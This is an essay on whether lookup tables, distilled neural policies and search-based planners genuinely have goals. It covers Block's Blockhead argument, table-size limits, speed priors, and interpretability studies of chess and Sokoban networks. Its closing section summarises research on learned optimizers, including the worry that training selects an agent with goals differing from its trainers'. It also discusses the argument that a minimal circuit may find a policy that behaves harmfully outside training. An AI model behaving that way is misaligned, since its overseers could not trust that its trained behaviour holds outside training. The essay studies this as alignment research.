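The argument depends on the judgment that the machine is no more intelligent than a toaster, which Block supports with comparisons. Someone could play two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other, and the brilliant games would not be evidence of that person's intelligence. A two-way radio also gives sensible replies, but the person at the other end hears the questions, whereas the team that wrote the machine's replies finished its work before the conversation started. Block thinks the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, because its processing would be just as simple, so his judgment doesn't rest merely on the fact that it echoes other people.

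### From intelligence to goals

The corresponding argument about goals starts from the claim that a system has a goal if it has the capacity to serve that goal in every situation it could face. The delivery robot with a finished lookup table takes the shortest route on every job, as the robot with a planner does, but it never compares two routes. If this means it lacks the goal, then a system's policy alone doesn't determine whether it has one.

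The toaster comparison is less persuasive for goals, since having a goal may require much less than having thoughts. Someone could agree with Block about intelligence and still say the table robot wants to deliver parcels.

Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, goes further and attributes both intelligence and desires to such systems. In Pelczar's example, a computer with a huge set of spreadsheets replaces a person's brain. For each pattern of signals from the senses, the open spreadsheet lists the signals to send to the muscles and the number of the next spreadsheet to open. The body behaves exactly as before. Pelczar argues that our beliefs and desires are whatever features of the brain are directly responsible for the behavior that we take as a sign of them. Pelczar takes these features to be the relations between the brain's inputs and outputs, all of which the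 spreadsheets preserve.

The philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson object that such a table is static. Everything is in place beforehand and only the active entry changes, whereas a person's earlier thoughts help shape the later ones. Pelczar replies that the past does shape the computer's responses, because earlier inputs determine which spreadsheet is open. Pelczar also argues that writing the responses down in advance makes no difference, since a person would still have a mind even if a demon had recorded before their birth how their brain would respond to everything.

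This reply answers the charge that the table has no memory, but it leaves part of the behavior unexplained. The relation between inputs and outputs specifies that the robot turns left at the mill on job 17. To explain why it turns left and not right, we need the search that found the left turn to be shorter. The robot with the planner did that search itself, while the depot's computer did it for the robot with the table. This difference affects how hard the robots are to reprogram. Replacing "shortest route" with "least fuel" in the planner changes a few bits and redirects every delivery. To make the same change in the table, somebody has to work out new rows for up to 1,000 jobs.

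### One value for both robots

K, Kt and logical depth are defined on behavior, so they have the same values for a perfect copy and its original. The same is true of Kosoy's score for goal-directed intelligence, which is calculated over every program that could produce the policy, regardless of which one the robot runs. Telling the two robots apart requires measuring the programs inside them. The table below uses the earlier figures for 1,000 jobs and assumes, as before, that no short program finds the routes faster than the planner.

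| | Robot with planner | Robot with table |
|---|---|---|
| **Measured on the behavior** | | |
| K | At most 500 bits | At most 500 bits |
| Kt | At most 540 bits | At most 540 bits |
| Logical depth | About 2^40 steps | About 2^40 steps |
| Kosoy's score | 115 bits | 115 bits |
| **Measured on the robot's own program** | | |
| Length | 500 bits | 20,000 bits |
| Running time per job | 2^30 steps | A few steps |
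| Working memory | 100 cells | 10 cells |
| Length plus logarithm of total running time | 540 bits | 20,014 bits |

An imperfect copy doesn't help much. Suppose a table covers one hour and the machine then stops responding, while the original would have continued. A program can reproduce the copy's behavior by running the original and stopping it after 3,600 seconds. Storing that number takes about 12 bits, so the copy's K exceeds the original's by at most 12 bits plus a little code.

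If running time is measured on the mechanism itself, the lookup table has the advantage. Block's machine seems mindless because it does so little when it answers, and a penalty for computation favors machines that do little. The table robot scores worse only because its program is 40 times as long, and that length depends on what counts as part of the robot. If it fetched each route from the depot by radio, its own program would be tiny.

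Measuring the logical depth of the stored programs reverses the usual association between depth and planning. The table is as deep as the routes, because a short, fast program can convert either into the other. The planner is shallow if its code is close to the shortest possible. An engineer who opened both robots would then find the evidence of a long computation in the robot with the table, which doesn't search.

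### How large the table would be

The robot's table takes up 2.5 kilobytes. For conversation, Block assumes that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour-long conversation contains 100 sentences, which makes 10^1,500 possible conversations. The tree has to store only one reply to each remark, so the number it must cover depends only on the judge's 50 sentences. That number is about 10^750, still far more than the number of particles in the universe.

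McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, made a more careful estimate. If the judge can type up to 500 characters per turn, there are about 10^989 possible inputs, most of them gibberish. Restricting the judge to 10,000 common words, with a few invented words and some punctuation, leaves about 10^367. Over 50 turns this gives

(10^367)^50 = 10^18,350

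positions in the tree. (McDermott writes 10^17,500, which seems to be a slip but doesn't affect the argument.) For comparison, the volume of the observable universe is about 2 × 10^185 cubic Planck lengths. A Planck length is about 10^−35 meters, and physicists doubt that anything could store information on a smaller scale.

The machine needs little working memory. McDermott points out that a few kilobytes are enough to record the current position in the tree. Recording one of 10^18,350 positions takes about 61,000 bits.

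Block suggested that tricks could shrink the table. For example, a judge might say "My name is Pradeep" and later ask the machine to repeat the name. A full table needs a separate branch for every name the judge could give, while a program that stores the name in a variable needs only one. McDermott objected that such tricks are ordinary programming, because each one replaces many entries with a rule. A table shortened enough to fit into the universe has therefore become a different kind of program, and Block's argument doesn't show that this program would be unintelligent.

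### Shieber's limit

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, used the table's size to defend the Turing Test. Since the number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length, so does the storage a memorizing machine needs. But the judge sees only a few conversations, and a small table could cover those. Shieber therefore needed to show that passing a few tests is evidence of how the machine would do on all the others.

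Suppose that a machine can respond sensibly in at most half of all possible conversations, and that the judge samples k of them at random. The probability that the machine does well in more than three quarters of the sample is less than

e^(−k/16).

This chance is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. A machine that passes can therefore almost certainly handle most conversations, including those that never took place.

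The remaining step is to estimate how much the universe could store. If every cubic Planck length could hold one bit, the universe could hold at most 10^184 bits, which Shieber generously rounds up to 10^200. English carries about five bits per word, so there are roughly 2^(5n) conversations of n words. This number reaches 10^200 when n is about 133, which is 40 seconds of speech at 200 words per minute. If the estimate of the universe's capacity were too low by 1,000 orders of magnitude, the limit would still be about four minutes. A full hour at the same rate gives 2^60,000, or about 10^18,060 conversations, which is close to the corrected number from McDermott's method.

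*There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) gives an even shorter limit. A stored reply is useless if its signal arrives after the conversation has ended, so only storage close enough for the signal to arrive in time counts.

| Assumption about the store | Longest conversation |
|---|---|
| As large as the universe, one bit per cubic Planck length | 36.6 seconds |
| The same in a universe ten times as old | 37.2 seconds |
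| Close enough for signals to arrive in time | 27.1 seconds |
| Also subject to a limit from quantum gravity, by which capacity depends on surface area | About 18 seconds |
| One mile in radius, a trillion bits per cubic centimeter | 5.6 seconds |

Extra storage hardly helps, since ten times as much adds only 0.2 seconds.

Block had anticipated objections about size. The machine only had to be logically possible, because Block was arguing against a claim about what intelligence is. Block added that matter somewhere might be infinitely divisible, in which case the tapes could fit inside a head. Shieber answers that the surface-area limit holds however finely matter divides, but grants that a memorizing machine is conceivable and that passing the test therefore doesn't logically guarantee intelligence.

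Someone who attributes goals to actual systems can use Shieber's reasoning without settling that dispute. If a system handles more unrelated situations than it has room to store, it isn't working from a complete table. It may still not be searching, because a trained network can respond without searching and takes up far less space than a table. The reasoning doesn't help with small worlds. The delivery robot has ample room for a 2.5-kilobyte table, so its behavior on those 1,000 jobs gives no reason to rule one out.

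### Requiring compression

Dowe and Hajek (1997), in *A computational extension to the Turing Test*, proposed adding a requirement to the test. In McDermott's summary, the system's program must also be of reasonable size, so that it compresses information about the world. Block's lookup table fails this requirement because it contains every reply in full.

The proposal amounts to comparing the length of the robot's program with the length of its behavior written out. With 1,000 jobs, this favors the robot with the planner. With ten jobs, it would favor the robot that uses a list instead of planning, because the list would be shorter than the planner's program. Compression also isn't specific to goals, since a short program can generate the digits of pi without having a goal.

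Block considered a similar amendment, which requires a system to avoid an exponential explosion of search. He reports that Dennett supported it. Block replied that the amendment gives up the original position, since it makes intelligence depend on internal processing. Also, if the system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, a table might qualify when the test is short, but if it has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might not qualify, because human thinking may also rely on methods that work only for problems of limited size. Shieber's calculation weakens the objection about short tests, because a full table can't postpone the explosion even for a minute.

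Block also described a computer that imitates a person by calculating the path of every particle in their body. It doesn't need exponential storage, yet Block thought it arguably wasn't intelligent. Block later told Shieber that this claim went too far. In the case of goals, a program that simulated the delivery robot's circuits particle by particle would still search for each route, only far more slowly.

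### Turning a planner into a table

McDermott thinks even the full table may be intelligent. In McDermott's view, people who compare it to someone looking up square roots are judging the lookup code instead of the table. The lookup code corresponds to a computer's processor, which mechanically follows instructions whatever program it runs. The table is the program, and an automatic procedure could have derived it from an intelligent program.

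The delivery robot shows how the procedure works. Its program reads a job, searches for a route and drives. A compiler, which is a program that translates and optimizes other programs, can turn this into a table without changing any delivery:

1. It replaces the general code with 1,000 branches, one for each possible job.
2. Within a branch the job is known, so the compiler runs the search in advance and puts the resulting route in its place.
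3. No branch now uses the goal, the map or the planner, so the compiler deletes them.

McDermott proves that the same can be done to a program that converses for a limited time. Such a program repeatedly reads a remark, reacts to it and updates its memory. The compiler adds a branch for each of the 10^367 possible remarks, computes the reply and the new memory in each, and repeats this until the branches cover the full hour of conversation. It draws any random numbers in advance. The resulting program is equivalent to Block's table.

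Ordinary compilers routinely make smaller changes of this kind, and McDermott sees no plausible point at which the program could lose its intelligence. So if a computer model of Aunt Bertha had beliefs and desires, the table would have them too. The argument assumes that such a model is possible, at least if we set aside conscious experience.

The robot loses its ability to find a route one job at a time, without crossing a sharp boundary. After the compiler has processed 400 of the robot's 1,000 jobs, the robot still searches on the other 600. After the compiler has processed all 1,000, the robot never searches and has lost the ability entirely.

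The compiler's work is also less mindless than McDermott suggests. To compute the reply in a branch, it has to run the model on that branch's remark, or do something equivalent. If running the model involves beliefs and desires, they occur while the compiler builds the table, and the table is a record of them.

McDermott accepts this reasoning when people write the table. An actor could answer the judge as Aunt Bertha. A crowd of actors could instead prepare answers to every possible remark one turn ahead, then two turns ahead, and finally for the whole hour. According to McDermott, the judge is still talking to the actors at every stage, so their table only transmits their mental states. The two arguments have the same form and could be about identical tables, but one concludes that the table has a mind and the other that it is a recording.

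McDermott does show that simple lookup code doesn't make the whole system trivial, because the difficult work may have gone into producing the entries.

A different reply to Block is that the machine lacks intelligence because its linguistic behavior falls short. On this view, the example doesn't show that inner processes matter. It even supports a form of behaviorism, since a system could be chaotic inside and still be intelligent if it behaved in the right way. The machine's behavior might fall short because it only matches typed sentences, so it can't comment on a noise in the room or on this morning's news. Block answers that a person who has been out of touch for years is still intelligent, and that a robot with a lookup table covering all its senses could respond to the noise.

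When applied to goals, the behavioral reply is right about incomplete tables. If a table has no entry for a closed road, closing that road reveals the gap in the robot's behavior, so nobody needs to look inside the robot. But if the table covers every closure, behavior can't distinguish the robot from the system it copies.

### Where the computation went

Since the robot's table is about 2^40 steps deep, the slow growth law implies that a computation of roughly that length, such as the compiler's searches, almost certainly took place before the first delivery. Copying the finished table takes only about 20,000 steps, so a thousand robots can share the result of one long computation.

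Coin tosses would produce this particular table with probability 2^−20,000, so anyone who finds it should assume that something searched for short routes.

The goal that explains a lookup table's behavior can belong to a system other than the table's author. Suppose a rival company follows a robot that uses a planner to choose its routes, and records those routes in a table for months. The company did none of the searching and may care only about selling the table. The robot did the long computation, and its goal explains why the routes are short.

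Even when the maker did the search, the table preserves the maker's past goal. If the depot decides to save fuel but sends no new table, the robot keeps minimizing distance. Its turns are then correctly predicted by the depot's old goal rather than its present one.

For the jobs it covers, a customer can rely on the table to serve the goal of short routes, whoever made the table. If we call the goal the robot's own, we also predict that the robot will find a new route when the old one no longer works. The table robot can't do this unless the depot sends new rows, and the rival's robot has to wait until someone can copy another route.

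If the table did come from coin tosses, no planner ever ran and no one pursued the goal. The goal-plus-planner description would still take only 500 bits and predict all 20,000 turns correctly.

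## Policies distilled from search

A lookup table contains only answers that someone has already worked out. Engineers can use such answers to train a neural network, which then produces answers for other situations too. Like a table, the trained policy takes little computation to run, but it can be much shorter and may handle jobs that nobody planned in advance. Some of the strongest chess engines contain such networks, so it is a practical question whether a network of this kind pursues the goal of the search it learned from.

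### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, distinguishes two ways of finding good answers. Direct optimization searches for an answer when a situation arises. Amortized optimization learns a function ahead of time that maps situations straight to answers, which spreads the computation needed for learning over all later uses.

Millidge's formulas concern statistical inference, where the answer is a set of parameters, but they carry over to actions. A direct optimizer computes

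a*(s) = argmax_a U(s, a)

anew for each situation s, where U(s, a) is the value of taking action a in s. An amortized optimizer starts with a dataset D that pairs situations with good actions a*, and fits the parameters φ of a function f:

φ* = argmin_φ E_D[ L(a*, f_φ(s)) ].

Here, L measures the error when the function outputs f_φ(s) instead of a*, and E_D is the average over the dataset. After training, the system acts by computing f_φ(s) and no longer uses U.

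With unlimited computation, direct optimization finds the best action according to U, whereas training on D yields only the best possible description of D. If the delivery depot's dataset contains no closed roads, more training on it won't teach the robot to take detours. One reader of Millidge's essay objected that the extra computation could instead go into producing more data, which might eliminate the difference.

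Many systems combine direct and amortised optimisation, so a summary of Beren's essay "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation" presents them as the ends of a spectrum. People also combine them, driving familiar routes out of habit and planning unfamiliar ones.

### How a network learns from a search

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes how the open-source chess engine Leela Chess Zero alternates between search and learning. Leela's network gives each legal move a probability and estimates the result of the game. A tree search uses these numbers to decide which continuations to examine, and it returns most often to the promising ones. The engine then plays the move that the search visited most. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities match each move's share of the visits. If the network gave a knight move 20 percent and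 the search spent 70 percent of its visits on it, training pushes that probability toward 70 percent. The next search starts from better estimates, and after many rounds the network can produce in a single pass much of what used to require a search.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, distilled another engine, Stockfish 16, in one round. They took 10 million human games, containing about 530 million positions, from the website Lichess. For each legal move in each position, Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning, which produced 15.3 billion examples. The researchers then trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to predict these estimates. The largest has 270 million parameters. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for every legal move and picks the one with the highest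 prediction, without searching through the moves that could follow.

Against people on Lichess, this program reached a rating of 2895 in fast games, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33 percent of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data, so it can't have memorized most of the answers. In a tournament between programs, it was rated 412 points below its teacher, Stockfish with 50 milliseconds per move, which corresponds to an expected score of about 0.09 per game.

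### A learned policy for the delivery robot

Suppose the depot trains a small network on the routes that its crude planner found. The network takes 5,000 bits to write down and needs 2^12 steps, about 4,000, to produce a route. We now have to drop the earlier assumption that the routes have no direct description shorter than the table, and assume instead that the 1,000 routes share enough stretches of road for 5,000 bits to describe them all.

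| Description for 1,000 jobs | Length | Steps per job | Total under Kt | Total at one bit per million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, map and planner | 500 | 2^30 | 540 | About 1,074,000 |
| Learned policy | 5,000 | 2^12 | 5,022 | 5,004 |
| Table | 20,000 | About 20 | 20,014 | 20,000 |

Under Kt, the learned policy has a lower total than the table from the 251st job on, but the goal-plus-planner description has a far lower total than either. The network runs in 2^12 steps instead of the planner's 2^30, which saves only 18 bits, so it would have to fit into 518 bits to tie with the 500-bit goal-plus-planner description. If the penalty is instead proportional to running time, the learned policy has the lowest total of the three.

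These figures assume that the network copies the planner perfectly. Suppose instead that it makes 100 wrong turns, where the planner would have chosen differently at the same junction. The goal-plus-planner description then has to list these exceptions, which adds about 900 bits. The total of about 1,440 is still much lower than 5,022. If the network makes more than about 720 wrong turns, or 3.6 percent, and they follow no simple pattern, writing out the network itself gives the lower total.

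### Charging for the training

The total of 5,022 treats the finished network as given. Kosoy's definition of goal-directed intelligence, however, has a separate term for precomputation, so a description may also produce the network by training it. Such a program contains the goal, the map and the planner, plus, say, 200 bits of training code that includes a random seed. It searches for all 1,000 routes, trains the network on them and prints the result. If this takes 2^42 steps and both kinds of time have a price of 1, the learned policy costs

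700 + 42 + 12 = 754 bits,

compared with about 5,025 for a program that simply contains the network.

The training program produces the same network, so it also reproduces the network's mistakes and doesn't need a list of exceptions. Once the network makes about 18 patternless wrong turns, the training program has a lower total under Kt than the planner with exceptions. The best description of an imperfect copy may therefore contain the goal only in the part that runs before the first delivery.

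Training programs aren't always this short. At 16 bits per parameter, the chess network by Ruoss and colleagues takes about 4.3 billion bits. A program to retrain it would have to contain the 10 million human games or some way to generate them. Leela trains on games it plays against itself, so a program could generate those games from the rules of chess, the training code and a random seed.

The weight given to precomputation also affects how much a difficult goal adds to Kosoy's score. The robot scores 115 bits if its policy has no mistakes, whichever program it carries. If precomputation didn't count, and this also removed half of the 40 bits for the time to evaluate the goal and simulate the map, the score would fall to 95. If each route took 300 bits and only brute force could find it, the score would fall from about 400 to about 100. None of the search would count, since it could all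 be done in advance, and little would be left except the length of the planner's code.

#### Spreading the cost over many uses

A robot that searches afresh for every delivery uses 2^30 steps per delivery. The network uses 2^42 steps in training, before the first delivery, and then 2^12 per delivery. After about 4,100 deliveries, the two have used the same number of steps. After a million deliveries, training accounts for about 4.4 million steps per delivery, roughly 1/240 of a search.

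If the charge is one bit per million steps, training adds about 4.4 million bits in total, but only 4.4 bits per delivery when spread over a million deliveries. Under a logarithmic charge, a single delivery that is charged for all of the training adds 42 bits for time, and spreading the training over more deliveries cannot reduce this below the 12 bits for running the network. The number of uses can therefore decide the comparison under a proportional charge, but it changes the total by at most 30 bits under a logarithmic charge.

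Stockfish's evaluations for the chess network would have taken about 8,864 days on a single processor. That is enough time to search 510 million positions for 1.5 seconds each, or about 13 million games at 40 moves per game. Distillation saves computation only after that many games, even if we ignore the computation needed to train and run the network.

### Look-ahead inside the network

Ruoss and colleagues claimed only that their program uses no explicit search when it plays. Something like a search could still happen inside the network. Millidge thought it would be hard to build a powerful internal optimizer into networks that run a fixed number of layers without loops. A reader replied that nobody knows what such networks can't do.

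Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined a network of this type, a 15-layer version of Leela's. They used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker network didn't. For each puzzle, they ran the network on the original position and on a slightly altered one, then copied the internal values for a single square from the altered run into the original run. If the network looks ahead, the values for the square the player will move to after the opponent's reply should affect its output, even though nothing has happened there yet.

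Replacing the network's internal values for that square in one of the later layers reduced the odds of the correct move, on average, by as much as a drop in its probability from 50 to 13 percent. Excluding that square and the target of the immediate move, the most influential square in each puzzle had an average effect equivalent to a drop from 50 to only about 37 percent. A simple classifier could also read the player's move after next from the network's internal values with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for an untrained network. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines of play.

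Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that a chess network looks ahead. In 609 puzzles with two promising lines, disrupting the squares involved in one line often led the network to choose the other. Using a classifier, Cruz also found traces of moves up to the player's fourth, although accuracy was low at that distance. How much the network looked ahead depended strongly on the type of position.

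#### When look-ahead doesn't determine the move

Sandmann and colleagues showed that the network can find the right move and still not play it. They applied its output stage to the intermediate layers to see which move each layer favored. In 8,648 puzzles, some intermediate layer favored the correct move but the final output was a different move. Jenner's tests gave similar results on these puzzles, so the look-ahead was working. About 87 percent of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead.

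The researchers tested whether a general tendency toward safe play was responsible by shifting the network's internal values so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7 percent of the puzzles. They also ran the search that generates Leela's training data. It spent an average of 93.1 percent of its visits on the correct move, so the network was not copying a mistake of the search. A habit that works well in ordinary games had apparently carried over to positions where it fails.

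#### Plans in a network that never saw a search

A network can learn similar planning without a search to imitate. Researchers have studied one that learned the puzzle game Sokoban only from rewards. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets, and a single wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Unlike Leela's network, this one has loops, so it can keep revising what it has computed.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) could predict the movements of boxes up to 50 steps ahead from the network's internal values, with over 90 percent accuracy. When they changed the values that represented a box's next direction, the box moved accordingly in 49 percent of cases. Six extra rounds of computation before the first move raised the share of levels solved by 4.7 percentage points. But the researchers found no sign that the network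 scored competing plans and chose the best. They concluded, with low confidence, that it has plans but doesn't search.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) described a similar network as evaluating its plans. In one level, the network dropped a short route that turned out to be blocked and formed a longer one. It extended plans forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, in several places at once, which the paper compared to a known search method. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) then traced part of the mechanism to some of the network's connections, which encode how each move changes a position and so form part of an environment model.

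For a network to count as searching, Bush and colleagues require it to evaluate plans by their predicted consequences. The 2024 Sokoban study also requires it to choose among competing plans by value. In the cases of Leela and the Sokoban network, the program around the network does no search, but the network itself does at least some of what a planner does. None of these studies examined the transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained, but Jenner and colleagues think it may also look ahead because it resembles Leela's network in design and strength.

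### Whose goal is it?

An influential definition makes the answer depend on the computation inside the system. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or similar options for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. By this definition, the robot with the planner is an optimizer, the robot with the table isn't, and the robot with the network is one only if the network itself searches.

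The best reason for this requirement is that a system that computes its actions from a goal should keep serving that goal when circumstances change, while rules selected for one environment may stop working in another. The requirement also avoids contrived goals, such as behaving like a bottle cap, which every bottle cap achieves perfectly.

But the boundary is hard to draw in practice. The chess program by Ruoss and colleagues scores every legal move by its estimated chance of winning and picks the best, which is arguably a search one move deep. They also trained a version that outputs a move directly, without comparing the options. It would be odd if only one of the two pursued victory. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective. Leela's overridden solutions are a reason to doubt that it is sufficient, because a network can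 look ahead successfully and then act on something else.

Someone who cares mainly about prediction can count a fast policy as pursuing a goal whenever it reaches the goal across varied situations. For example, a commuter who drives home without thinking about the route is still going home. In the discussion of Millidge's distinction, one reader similarly called amortized optimization one of several tools for choosing actions that steer toward outcomes. The robot's customers can use its goal to predict the parcel's arrival equally well whether or not the robot searches.

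It is hard to decide which situations are varied enough. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. It may succeed in thousands of new mazes like these, and we still wouldn't know whether it is heading for doors or for red things. Testing it in a maze with a blue door and a red box would show which.

On another view, the goal belongs to the training process, and the policy only inherits habits that served it. Millidge describes amortized agents this way, as repeating and generalizing what earned reward in the past. Leela's excessive caution fits this description, as does a weakness in the program by Ruoss and colleagues. Their training data gave every forced checkmate a winning chance of 100 percent, however many moves it took. In overwhelming positions, several moves tied, so the program could switch between winning plans without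 completing any. The researchers had to let Stockfish choose the move in many such positions. A player whose goal was to win would have had a reason to finish the game, but the network had learned only to predict Stockfish's estimates.

Habits explain less when a network solves a problem that wasn't in its training. Training is over when the Sokoban network is given a new level, so the plan for that level must come from the network. A goal can also come from an earlier process without still belonging to it. Evolution selected people for reproduction, yet people who decide not to have children are pursuing their own goals.

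Whether precomputation is counted affects this dispute because it determines which system the description covers. The 754-bit program describes the depot and the robot together and contains the goal, while the 5,000-bit network describes only the robot and may not contain the goal. As under the speed prior, evidence of a search in the robot's history doesn't show that the robot itself has the goal.

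### Changing the goal or the situation

Changing the goal shows what the robot can do on its own. A planner needs only the new goal, while the depot has to retrain the network on new routes. Most of the chess networks discussed here can't be tested this way, because their only input is the position. The program by Ruoss and colleagues is a partial exception. It could play to lose by picking the move with the lowest predicted chance of winning, but its predictions would help little if the new goal were to keep the queen as long as possible.

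Another test is to put the robots in an unfamiliar situation, such as a closed road. For a fair comparison, both robots must be told about the closure, since even a planner with an outdated map would drive to the barrier. The Sokoban network did well on a test of this kind. It had trained on 10-by-10 levels, and after researchers replaced its final output stage, it solved larger ones, including a 13-by-17 level.

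*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (February 2026) applied several such tests to GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight language model from OpenAI. The model had to reach a goal square in grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, with varying numbers of walls. It wrote out its reasoning before each move, so its choices drew on both what it had learned in training and computation it did before acting.

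The model's moves became less accurate as the grids got larger and had more walls. Reflecting, rotating or transposing a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference, which suggests the model was responding to the task and not to accidental features of the layout. When it needed a key to open a door on the way, it succeeded in all 100 trials.

With the door removed, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 percent of trials, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were toward the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one contained a useless key, the model picked up the key in 67 percent of trials. The researchers suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A planner that used the stated goal to compute shortest paths would not have favored the key.

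The researchers also trained classifiers to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its internal values. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were wrong in the actual grid would have been right in the reconstructed one, so many of the failures may reflect an inaccurate picture of the grid and not a different goal. Another classifier predicted the model's next move with 42 percent accuracy before the written reasoning and 66 percent after it, compared with 25 percent for guessing. But the evidence that the model used this information is weak, because changing internal values affected its moves only when the researchers intervened in all layers at once.

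A distilled policy can pass the test of changed goals if its training covered enough of them. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved what such an agent must have learned. They consider agents that receive a goal as input and can observe their environment fully. Suppose an agent achieves every goal made up of at most n successive sub-goals with a probability of at least 1 − δ times the best possible. An algorithm can then work out the environment from the agent's policy alone. If an action leads to some outcome with probability P, the algorithm's estimate is wrong by at most

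√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 1/2, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075. But an agent can be perfect at goals that involve only the immediate result of its next action without having learned any of these probabilities.

The proof makes no assumptions about how the agent works, so it also applies to a lookup table with entries for all these goals. As Richens and colleagues point out, it shows that the policy encodes a model of the environment, not that the agent plans with that model. A failure to adapt can therefore reveal a narrow distilled policy, but a broad one may behave just like a planner. To tell a broad distilled policy from a planner, researchers have to look inside the system and check whether the look-ahead they find determines the action, as Sandmann and colleagues did with Leela.

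## Whether a penalty on running time selects against search

Someone who can't look inside a trained network can still estimate how likely it is to be searching if they know which programs training tends to produce. A speed prior can model that tendency. The clerk at the depot might instead use a speed prior to rank explanations, which doesn't change the robot, whereas a training process that favors fast programs affects what the robot runs. If such a process favors stored answers over search, good deliveries by a trained robot are weaker evidence that it plans.

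### Why short programs favor search

Hubinger and colleagues use the example of a maze to argue that training may select for search. A list of every turn in one long maze takes more bits than a general procedure for finding a way through any maze. A training process that strongly favors short programs might therefore produce a general maze solver even if its data contained only one maze. A penalty on running time should have the opposite effect, because it favors working out useful rules during training, before the program runs.

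They also offer a simple model of when search pays. It measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining candidates. Training supplies P bits in total for N situations, each of which needs a different response. Producing a program that supplies x bits of its own in every situation uses up f(x) of them, and the situations share the rest. Each situation then gets

(P − f(x))/N + x

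bits. This is more than the P/N bits available without search whenever N is greater than f(x)/x. If the delivery robot's planner used up 500 bits and supplied 20 bits per job, search would pay from the 26th job on, just as it does under K. The model has no charge for running time, although the computation available to the program limits x.

### "Exorcizing the Speed Prior?"

The essay *Exorcizing the Speed Prior?* argues that a logarithmic charge for time removes the advantage of search. It responds to the worry that training might pick out an intelligent agent whose goals differ from those of the people doing the training. The essay calls its own argument "very fake", since it depends on an assumption that nobody has justified. The argument has five steps:

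1. Assume that an agent can be intelligent only by trying every possibility or by containing knowledge that shortens the search. Each bit of knowledge halves the time.
2. Use a prior that weighs time against length as Levin complexity does.
3. As with the combination lock, finding an n-bit answer by brute force then adds as many bits as storing it.
4. An agent with k bits of knowledge adds k bits for length and n − k bits for time, which again makes n.
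5. No agent therefore has more weight than a program that simply contains the answer the agent would have found.

A reader objected to the assumption with the example of linear equations in which every unknown is 0 or 1 and only the parity of each sum matters. Trying all values of n unknowns takes up to 2^n attempts. Gaussian elimination, which removes one unknown at a time, takes about n³ steps, and its program has a fixed length. If that length is 500 bits, the program reduces the time for 1,000 unknowns from 2^1000 steps to about 2^30, whereas the assumption would let 500 bits of knowledge reduce it only to 2^500. If the equations are available as input, the program's total is about 530 bits, compared with 1,000 for storing a patternless solution. A short program can therefore be fast without brute force or a stored answer.

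The assumption also fails for the delivery robot. Finding all 1,000 routes as a single 20,000-bit answer could take 2^20,000 attempts, but searching for one route at a time takes 2^40 steps, and the search loop needs very little code. The essay's argument holds only for an answer that nobody can split into parts or find by a cleverer method.

The reader granted that the assumption is more plausible for NP-hard problems, which are at least as hard as every problem in NP. But if NP-hard problems were a good model of intelligence, any intelligent agent would need an enormous program, and nobody could build one except by brute-force search. The reader thought it more likely that they are not a good model.

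The essay suggests that people think efficiently because evolution stored a lot of advice in their genes. Another reader put the human genome at about 4 billion bits and all the neuron firings in human history at about 10^36, which would add only 120 bits for time. Yet people have written far more text than those bits could account for under the essay's assumption that each bit can only halve the search. Someone replied that the advice could be a short learning program, which keeps the idea of advice from evolution but gives up that assumption.

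The essay also considers the possibility that the assumption is false and some kinds of intelligence don't look like search. Training may then favor those kinds, because they solve problems more efficiently than search does. The essay considers this the most likely case.

### Circuits that have no room for a long search

Circuit size penalizes running time far more heavily than Levin complexity does. The robot's crude planner needs about 2^30 gates, while a table needs very roughly one gate per stored bit, so the table is smaller until there are about 54 million jobs. The table is smaller than the planner that takes 2^15 steps per job until there are about 1,600 jobs.

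Hubinger and colleagues conjectured that the smallest circuit for a problem never searches internally. *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, a later post by Evan Hubinger, argues that it might. Suppose that, for some set of tasks, the smallest circuit that performs well on average works by searching for a policy and then running it, and that on one of the tasks it finds a policy that behaves harmfully outside training. One can merge all the tasks into one whose starting state determines what the system has to do. The performance requirement doesn't change, so the same circuit is still the smallest that meets it, and it still finds the harmful policy.

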